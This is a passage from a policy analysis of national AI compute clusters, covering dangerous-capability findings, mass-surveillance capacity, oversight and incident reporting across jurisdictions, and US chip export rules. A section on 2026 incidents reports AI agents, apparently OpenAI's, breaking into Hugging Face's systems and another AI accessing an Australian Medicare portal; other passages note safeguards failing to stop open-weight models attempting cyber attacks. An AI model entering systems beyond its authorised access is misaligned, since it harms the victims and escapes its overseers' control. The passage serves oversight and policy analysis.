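| Model | Month | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
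| Claude Mythos 5 | June | treated as reached | not crossed, a "much less clear" judgment than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | treated as reached | not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | reached | not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |

By autumn Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* listed Sonnet 5.5, from its cheaper model line, as having CB-1 capabilities too. In June Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors.

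The wording of CB-2 had changed shortly before these findings. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks companies' published terms, the older text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer text requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing the best specialists could have met the older wording and would not meet the newer one.

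Outsiders have limited ways to check the judgment. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive human tests. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May.

OpenAI similarly treats Astra as able to help novices create known threats but not able to help experts develop highly dangerous new ones. It sets a single level for biology and chemistry, giving priority to its biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The published evidence on chemical weapons is therefore limited.

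States already have trained biologists, and several built biological weapons long before AI could help, so evidence about novices is of little use for judging what a government would gain from a cluster. How much a model helps experts matters far more for a government, and the findings on that are uncertain. All of this evidence comes from tests and developers' judgment, and it includes no case of anyone making a weapon with a model's help.

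### Military planning, intelligence and surveillance

Public evidence on military uses is much weaker. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the think tank CFG, notes that armed forces had used AI for about a decade for uses such as drones and target detection. It predicts that general-purpose models will also assist with strategic decisions, but reports limited evidence that the models of the time added much to dual-use risks. No public test comparable to AISI's simulated network measures how much a model improves a campaign plan or an intelligence estimate, and armed forces have good reason to keep such results secret.

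Secrecy also gives general staffs a reason to want their own machines, because they will not want to send their plans to a foreign company's servers. AISI lists private hosting, with no data going back to the provider, among the benefits of open-weight models, and a defence ministry can use it as easily as a hospital can. A modest number of chips may be enough for planning, because a staff has a limited number of plans to examine.

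Intelligence work and mass surveillance involve far more material. Running DeepSeek-R1, the 200 MW cluster could in principle process about 8.6 trillion tokens a day. Assuming one person's speech and messages come to 20,000 tokens a day, the cluster could read those of about 430 million people. This figure is an estimate of capacity, not evidence of what any government does. A government would have to collect the data first, which may be the harder part. But governments that could already record a great deal have never had enough staff to read it all, and a cluster removes that limit.

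Surveillance of this kind needs many chips, but it can use a model that anyone can download instead of a frontier model, so the first link of the claim, about frontier scale, is too narrow to cover it. The harm would fall mainly on the people the host state governs, who are also the least able to find out what the cluster does. It would be grave, though different in kind from the mass deaths that make nuclear and biological weapons a concern for other states.

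### Automated AI research

Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive advantage depends on models that can do the work of AI researchers. The leading developers say their models cannot yet replace researchers. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real faults from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to repair. Astra scored 78 per cent, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below OpenAI's threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement.

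In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers on this work, and the research organisation METR reached the same conclusion in outside testing. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff. In September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was also well below its researchers and engineers.

Most of these are the developers' own judgments about work they know better than anyone. The developers also have an interest in the result, because a finding of High would require them to add safeguards. Replacing researchers is a demanding standard, and a model could make a research team much faster long before meeting it.

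Frontier AI research depends on a large cluster more than any other dangerous use does, because its experiments consume chips however good the programme's models are. Renting a closed model may not help much, because the provider can watch for attempts to develop rival frontier models and restrict them, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. A state with its own cluster and weights does not face this restriction.

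### What a cluster adds

A state that wants to misuse AI can start without a large cluster. It can download an open-weight model and run it on a modest number of chips, or rent access to a closed model and try to get past its safeguards. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models hardly impeded its cyber tests. When AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to attempt attacks, its safeguards did not stop it from doing so.

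How much a state would gain from its own frontier model therefore depends partly on how far downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the general lag at about four months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on external data. AISI has also measured the lag itself on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but performed like a closed model almost seven months older in the simulated networks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

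Kimi K3's 17 steps on The Last Ones fit this pattern, since Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged 16. On ExploitBench, however, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

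If the lag holds at four to seven months, a downloadable model will match Astra's cyber skills between January and April 2027. Criminals and small states will then have capabilities that the owner of a secret cluster could have had the previous autumn. By this argument, the danger from an opaque cluster is temporary, and controls on large sites delay it by a few months at considerable cost. The record of Gulf developers strengthens the argument. A host that secretly trained a model and finished half a year behind the frontier would have spent heavily on capabilities it could have downloaded free.

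The opposite argument is that a lead of a few months could be enough for a hostile state to gain lasting access to other countries' networks. AISI values the lag because organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before everyone else has the same tools. A hostile state that reached the frontier first could attack before those repairs were made, and could keep its access after losing its lead.

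The lag may also be longer than it looks, because it is measured between public releases and developers have their models earlier. OpenAI was testing Astra at least four weeks before release, and a state that controlled a developer would not have to wait for the launch. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the strongest closed models kept a clear advantage in long operations, where an attacker has to work reliably and recover from setbacks.

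Companies may also stop publishing strong weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. If he is right, open-weight progress depends partly on access to closed models, and open-weight models would fall further behind if American companies managed to cut off that access.

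For cyber attacks, the second argument is stronger, but it applies only to a state that can reach the frontier. Chips alone won't get it there, though it could steal a frontier model's weights and run them on its own cluster. For biology, a few months probably matter less. Few of the novices finished even the core tasks in eight weeks with a laboratory provided, and a weapons project would have to solve many practical problems that no model removes. Releasing a model that gave expert teams real help would matter more than the months before the release, since nobody can recall the copies.

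A single attack needs very little computing, so the advantage of a large cluster is the number of attacks it could run. At list prices, one full attempt on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The 200 MW cluster could in principle process the tokens for one such attempt every second with a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, or every ten seconds with one ten times larger. An attacker working at that scale would soon run short of other resources, such as ways into the target networks and people to exploit what the models found.

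An operator could rent the same capacity, but the company renting out the chips has billing records and can end the contract. Owning the cluster, or governing the territory where it stands, removes much of the risk of being detected or cut off. This advantage remains when new open-weight models are released. It is greatest for surveillance and automated research, which need large amounts of computing for as long as they continue.

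## What oversight consists of and where it is missing

Misusing a cluster is safer for its owner when nobody can notice the work or cut it off. Whether anybody can depends on several arrangements, and a country can have some of them without the others:

- a duty to declare clusters or large training runs
- a regulator with power to enter sites, demand records and test models
- a duty to report incidents
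- disclosure of who owns the chips and who rents them
- independent courts, a free press and protection for whistleblowers
- access for foreign or international inspectors

Each oversight arrangement informs some people but not others. A company that files a report with a ministry does not inform the public. A photographer who flies over a site informs everyone, but only about the buildings. Assessing an arrangement therefore means identifying who still lacks information, whether the public, the host state's own institutions, or other states.

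### The reporting duties of Executive Order 14110

US President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it remained in force for almost fifteen months. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), it required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the Department of Commerce. Developers of the most capable models had to report any training under way or planned, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

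The order set provisional thresholds until Commerce chose its own. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It covered a cluster if the machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, so the 200 MW cluster would have been above the threshold and a cluster of 10,000 far below it. The words "single datacenter" left a gap, because each of the linked 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart describe would have only a twentieth of the computing power that triggered a report.

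The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for cyber attacks. The companies' foreign resellers would have to check customers' identities and pass on the same reports. These rules would have covered a Chinese firm that rented computing power in Virginia or from an American company's reseller in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian company that owned its chips.

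Some of this took effect. Commerce's export-control bureau had already sent a compulsory survey to developers it had identified, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports, which would also cover plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The proposal kept the 10^20 figure but applied it only to clusters with links of at least 300 gigabits per second.

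President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposed rule.

Even at its strongest, the order's reporting section gave only the federal government access to the reports, and it gave officials no right to enter a data centre. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues that the order's added checks on foreign customers also made American clouds less attractive in the Gulf, while Huawei was offering capacity in Riyadh and asking fewer questions. The article concedes that no wave of customers switching has been documented, so the effect may have been small. Still, a duty that binds only American suppliers gives customers who want to hide their activities a reason to use foreign suppliers.

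### American oversight in late 2026

Federal oversight is now voluntary. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to show the government their models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Pillsbury explains that the Director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) adds that the benchmarking process is classified.

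The detailed framework was due on 1 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported days later that the government was withholding it from the public. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release, partly so that members of Congress could use it when writing their own rules. Outsiders therefore don't know the terms on which American intelligence officials see the strongest models, though those officials may know a lot about them.

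The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to control its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the auditor's reports. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the one-page document has no legal force, no penalties and no supervising agency, and does not specify what an auditor must test.

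The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Until then, the accord is mostly a plan. It also concerns models more than hardware, and Amazon and Oracle, which own the chips at New Carlisle and Abilene, did not sign it.

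The binding duties come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

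New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. WXXI News reported in October that developers must register from November 2026. Illinois also has its own law. Neither law creates a register of clusters, and a federal law could invalidate both. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's database entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In July, the entry listed the plan as not enacted.

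Congress has passed no substitute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require incident reports and outside audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) describes a new draft of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than itself and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised investigations, but Trump can still veto the bills they pass.

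The bill that comes closest to creating a register of large sites is an environmental one. It would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their energy use, water use and pollution every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the figures apart from trade secrets. The reports would not cover training. Any fixed threshold also gives builders a reason to stay just below it, although the bill would count connected sites together. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*, mentions one data centre under construction in California with 49.5 MW of secured capacity, though that may be a coincidence.

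### The European Union's threshold and powers

In the European Union, oversight duties apply to models. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

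These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model through its ordinary interface or its source code, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the articles that give these powers lets officials enter a data centre.

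The Act's duties apply to any company that sells a model in Europe, even if it trained the model in Abu Dhabi. They do not apply to a company that trains a model in France and never puts it on the market, or to systems used only for defence or national security. The most worrying projects are the least likely to seek European customers, so the Act does little about secret programmes anywhere. European energy rules do require data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy performance each year, but the public sees only combined figures.

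The American threshold is ten times the European one, and the difference matters more as methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from an American law journal, was written when no known model had passed 10^26. Grok 4 has since reached five times that figure. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold, a run like Grok 4's would still be above the European threshold but below California's.

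Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run. The European total also includes compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, which makes it harder for a developer to stay under the threshold by moving work to later stages. According to the article, techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as using five times the training compute would, and in some cases as much as using more than twenty times.

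A training threshold misses two further risks. First, some small models are dangerous. The article cites MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers repurposed to look for poisons, and which proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Second, a cluster that only runs finished models, as one used for mass surveillance might, never triggers the reporting duty. The article recommends using thresholds as a filter to show officials where to look more closely. That is sensible for commercial developers, who will usually report honestly when the law is clear, but it gives no protection against an operator who doesn't report.

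### China, the Gulf and Malaysia

China's interim measures for generative AI (2023) require a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from and how the model works, and the company must cooperate. The authorities publish the names of registered services. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the government within hours.

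Chinese officials can thus demand more from their commercial developers than American federal officials can from theirs. But the measures exclude models that aren't offered to the public, and therefore most research. The state also does not report on its own clusters to outsiders, and Chinese newspapers and courts cannot easily force it to.

In the Gulf, the people who supervise a cluster can be the same people who operate it. When Abu Dhabi set up its AI policy council in January 2024, the chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and the national authority for data and AI. The leadership of either country can probably get any information it wants about a national cluster, but nobody independent of that leadership has the job of objecting to what it finds.

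American companies and officials provide most of the outside scrutiny in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 gave it a board seat, and War on the Rocks describes deeper audits and a licence that restricts who can enter a Microsoft-run site, including people from embargoed countries. These controls depend on export licences and contracts. They reassure the US government more than anyone else, and they give Emirati citizens and neighbouring governments no information.

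Malaysia's oversight concentrates on construction, land and electricity. The authorities approve the buildings and can measure how much power they use, but a foreign tenant in Johor Bahru does not have to tell them what it is training. The Cyber Security Act of 2024 requires operators of critical infrastructure to send details of an incident within six hours. The country's whistleblower law protects people who go to an enforcement agency, but not those who go to the press.

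The table assesses each host against the six parts of oversight. Its entries for China, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia describe published law as of the end of 2025. Unpublished rules may exist, and it is unknown what each state's security services can see.

| Host | Declaring clusters or runs | Power to enter and test | Incident reports | Ownership | Courts, press, whistleblowers | Foreign inspectors |
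|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal duty since January 2025; New York registers developers | Federal access to models is voluntary | To California; to New York from January 2027 | Listed companies disclose; tenants sometimes secret | Independent courts and press; some state protection for whistleblowers | No right of access |
| European Union | Models above 10^25 FLOP; energy data for sites | Commission can demand documents and test models | To the Commission and national authorities | Company registers with limited access; tenants not listed | Mostly independent; EU-wide whistleblower rules | None from outside, but the Commission supervises across all members |
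| China | Public services register; other training does not | Wide powers over public services | To the authorities, within hours | Company registers; tenants not listed | Under party control | No right of access |
| UAE | No AI-specific duty | No independent AI regulator | No AI-specific duty | Register for officials only | Press restricted; separate commercial courts in free zones | US checks through licences and contracts |
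| Saudi Arabia | No AI-specific duty | No independent AI regulator | Some cyber incidents, to the authorities | Register for officials only | Press restricted | US checks through licences and contracts |
| Malaysia | Building and power approvals only | No power specific to AI models | Critical infrastructure, within six hours | Register mainly for officials | Courts more independent than in the Gulf; limited whistleblower protection | No right of access |

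No jurisdiction in the table has every form of oversight. The European Union comes closest for models on its market. The United States has the strongest press and courts, but its federal duties are the weakest of any jurisdiction that has tried to write them. The last column is almost empty because no host gives a foreign or international body a general right to inspect an AI cluster, so governments that feel threatened by one must rely on intelligence, commercial leverage or trust.

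### The incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026, in which AI agents got into other organisations' systems, show who learns what about such break-ins, and how soon. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems over the previous weekend. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. Two outside groups, METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, also investigated. Fortune reported on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, that both had published their findings alongside OpenAI's.

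The other case involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June, and the Australian government learned of it only in September.

In the first case, the victim spoke up quickly, and OpenAI had the records to identify the source of the attack and let outsiders examine the incident. No federal AI law required OpenAI to allow this, and California's law may not have either. That law's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A break-in during a cyber test that hurt nobody does not clearly fit this definition. Much of what is publicly known about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI's decision to be open, which it made after the victim had already gone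 public.

In the Medicare case, Australia was one of "those at risk" for about three months without knowing it. Stricter American law would not automatically close that gap. California's incident reports go to a Californian office and New York's will go to New York, but neither state requires a developer to tell a foreign government that an AI system has been inside that government's computers.

If the cluster behind the Hugging Face attack had been in one of the other five jurisdictions, the break-in would still have become public, because Hugging Face would have noticed it and could have announced it. But the chance of learning who was responsible would have been different.

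In the European Union, a provider that had signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice would have had five days to report a serious cyber breach involving a model covered by the Act. The Commission could then have demanded the records without the developer's consent. In China, the government might well have known within a day if the operator obeyed the rules, but it would have had no duty to tell Hugging Face and strong diplomatic reasons not to. In the UAE or Saudi Arabia, reporting would have depended on the tenant. OpenAI, renting machines in Abu Dhabi, would have had the same logs and lawyers in California, and perhaps the same reasons to publish. A national developer would have reported, if at all, to a leadership that also ran the company. In Malaysia, the host state might have known the least, because the logs would have belonged to a foreign tenant and the operator might have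 seen only electricity use and network traffic.

This is an easy test for all of them, because the attack had a victim, Hugging Face, that could complain. If a host trained a dangerous model and kept it, or used its cluster to watch its own citizens, there would be no such victim to report it. So while the incidents are good evidence of how quickly news of an accident travels, they provide little evidence about whether anyone would notice deliberate misuse by a state.

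### Whether "opaque" only means "disfavoured"

Critics can object, with considerable justification, that American writers use "opaque" for countries they distrust and "commercially confidential" for their own. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Epoch AI's staff piecing together information about American sites from satellite pictures, building permits and the number of fans on the roofs. In November 2025 their map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch warned that even with a perfect picture of a site, outsiders may not know which company uses it.

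Some of the secrecy is contractual. Developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before they reveal a project. A bipartisan bill, the No Secrets for Data Centers Act, targets this practice, and its sponsor wants to include it in a larger package next year (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). In Memphis, dozens of gas turbines ran for months without air permits. Residents who can't find out what is burning next to their houses are unlikely to learn what a data center's chips are computing.

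A closed state may also watch its own clusters very closely. China's rules give officials more access to commercial models than the June order gives US officials, and a ruler who chairs the company does not need a reporting law to find out what it is doing. This kind of supervision could work as well as an open system, or better, against accidents and misuse by private tenants. A Chinese developer that lost control of its agents, for example, would have much to fear from its government.

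Domestic oversight works much less well against misuse by the host state, the danger that worries Aschenbrenner and most of those who followed him. A government cannot reassure other states by supervising itself, and this includes the United States. To officials in Beijing or Brasília, a cluster in Texas whose models the National Security Agency tests in secret looks no more open than one in Inner Mongolia. Both are opaque if the word means that other states cannot check them.

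The remaining difference is what happens after something goes wrong. In the United States, people outside the government can discover and publish information, and sometimes force a change. The aerial photographs of the Memphis turbines are one example. In November the Republican chairman of a House committee released records of chip licences that his own party's administration had approved, as Lau and colleagues report. The same month, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). There is little sign that anything similar could happen in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or Inner Mongolia.

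This is an advantage, but it is slow and works best for things people can see or copy. Turbines, permits and licence records leave traces that outsiders can understand, while the traces of a training run are in logs that only the operator and the tenant have. Courts and reporters could obtain those logs if an employee came forward, so whistleblower protection probably does more for the oversight of a cluster than any of the environmental disclosures now before Congress.

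## Who may buy the chips and who may rent them

The US government can often decide who gets AI chips, although no foreign inspector has a right to enter the clusters that use them. American companies design the chips that most developers want, and US export law also covers chips made elsewhere if their production is linked closely enough to the United States. For a cluster in the Gulf or South-East Asia, export licensing is the main outside legal check.

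### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, has to settle six questions about a sale:

1. What is the item? BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), its measure of computing power. An H100 has roughly 16,000 TPP.
2. Where is it going? BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners. The D groups mark particular worries, such as chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missiles (D:4) and countries under a US arms embargo, including China (D:5).
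3. Who is the ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the goods?
4. Who is the end user, and where is its ultimate parent company based? A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
5. What conditions should apply, such as limits on quantity, security measures or checks on customers?
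6. How will BIS enforce them? It can demand records, station officials abroad, punish violators and revoke the licence.

Depending on the answers, BIS may require no licence, judge the application case by case, or start from a presumption of denial.

This procedure suits physical shipments. The consignee is normally the data centre's owner or operator, while a tenant receives no goods and may be in another country. For years an exporter could name a Malaysian consignee and leave out the Chinese company that would rent every chip, and it was unclear whether this broke the law.

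In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country, with exceptions, and controlled the export of some model weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Covington, for the next eighteen months most countries outside the D groups could buy advanced chips without a licence, as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent company and did not intend a prohibited use. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed its classification for model weights. Licensing now applies mostly to chips and only occasionally to the models trained on them.

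The exception is a rule on sales to China, which also shows how far conditions can go. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, officials judge applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case. They previously presumed denial, and still do for faster chips. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

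- sales to China will not exceed half the computing power of the same product sold for use in the United States
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications
- the chips are not for military use or for weapons of mass destruction
- the recipient checks its customers, and BIS has a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places
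- a recipient that rents out the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees

The last two conditions concern what a cluster is used for, but the exporter, which earns money from the sale, has to vouch for them largely on its Chinese customer's word. The independent laboratory has no role once the chips have left the United States. Under the rule, BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, although American officials could probably visit a Malaysian site more easily than a Chinese one.

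### The July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates

BIS treats the UAE far more generously. In July 2026 it published a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect on 10 July. The rule moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. BIS was enforcing its chip licences only in certain D groups, so leaving D:4 would have freed every buyer in the country. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted a list of buyers:

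- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, still needs licences, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications that involve it. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

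A sale qualifies for the exemption only if the ultimate consignee and all the end users are on the list. Bans on particular uses and users still apply, so a listed company would need a licence if it knew the chips would train a model for Chinese military intelligence.

The government gave several reasons for the change. The UAE has worked with the United States against Iran for decades, has been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, and supported the American campaign in the current war. It has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. It also has its own export controls, and BIS has an export control officer there who works with the local authorities against smuggling. Most of these are reasons to reward an ally. The export controls and the officer make the chips more likely to stay in the country, but neither would reveal what an Emirati agency or company computes with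 them.

The exemption for the armed forces is the most important part when assessing the risk of misuse by a host state. A dual-use licence is supposed to establish whether a buyer is civil or military, but the UAE's armed forces need no licence for the chips. BIS can reasonably answer that the UAE is an ally whose forces the United States wants to strengthen and also sells weapons to, though that will not reassure neighbours who worry about an Emirati military cluster.

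#### What the rule leaves undefined

Under the explanatory part of the rule, G42 and Core42 must apply for renewal if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS did not define what counts as a US company. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control experts had never seen such language and didn't know whether to take it seriously. Becoming a US company could mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with the rules.

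Under the binding text, however, the two companies' status expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no reference to their becoming American. Even a reincorporated G42 would apparently need BIS to act for it to keep its status.

Changing the company's nationality would put it more firmly under American courts and regulators, but the machines would still be in the UAE, where the government could seize them.

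BIS also set no limit on the number of chips, no security standard and no requirement to name remote customers. The entries for G42 and Core42 give no addresses, so the public cannot learn from them where the chips will be. Unpublished agreements may fill some of these gaps, and G42 accepted security conditions in its dealings with Microsoft. But licence applications also provide information, and BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer a year across all types of goods.

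#### G42, Core42 and Humain

BIS distinguishes Emirati government agencies from Emirati companies, but the distinction is weak for G42 because the UAE's national security adviser chairs the company. G42 used to have ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that G42 has since divested from Huawei, but that Emirati state funds such as Mubadala still invest in China. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's status without restructuring the company.

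Saudi Arabia has narrower access than the UAE. In 2025 the United States approved purchases by the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Humain still depends on a licence that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE has a standing position in the regulations. Park attributes the gap partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and partly to compliance, since it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has an arrangement like the BIS officer in the UAE. Both countries have links with China, so those links don't clearly explain the gap. Huawei, for example, has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023.

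The less favoured country's arrangement is better for oversight because BIS can withdraw a licence from one user, which gives officials a reason to keep asking about that user.

### Chips that move on

Chips can reach a barred user in two ways. In the first, a company in a permitted country buys them and someone ships them on, perhaps through several resellers. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the lower end, so the size of this trade is largely unknown.

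Trade figures are suggestive at best. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after the US controls began. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. Some of that rise may only reflect where customers have their finance departments, since goods billed to Singapore can be delivered elsewhere.

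The case that dominated Washington in late 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that several federal agencies wanted to put the company on a list of entities suspected of smuggling American technology to China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted after a classified warning in May. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for eleven days in a scandal connected with Megaspeed. These suspicions and the political dispute don't establish how many chips were diverted. If Cantwell is right about the warning, though, officials had information about a possible diversion for months and didn't act on it, a failure that better monitoring would not have fixed.

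### Chips that stay put

Chinese companies barred from buying the chips can use them without smuggling by renting them in data centres outside China and sending their data over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals supply about a fifth of China's computing power.

For a long time, renting chips to Chinese companies looked legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the problem to a BIS rule of October 2023, which restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly cover renting. Companies then built data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to serve Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. In May 2025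 BIS warned that a licence might be necessary if somebody knew that a model trained for a Chinese company would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

Nvidia now refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit. This limit still allows a Chinese firm to rent many chips at a large site. With 40 per cent of the 200 MW cluster, it would have 60,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight months.

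#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided.

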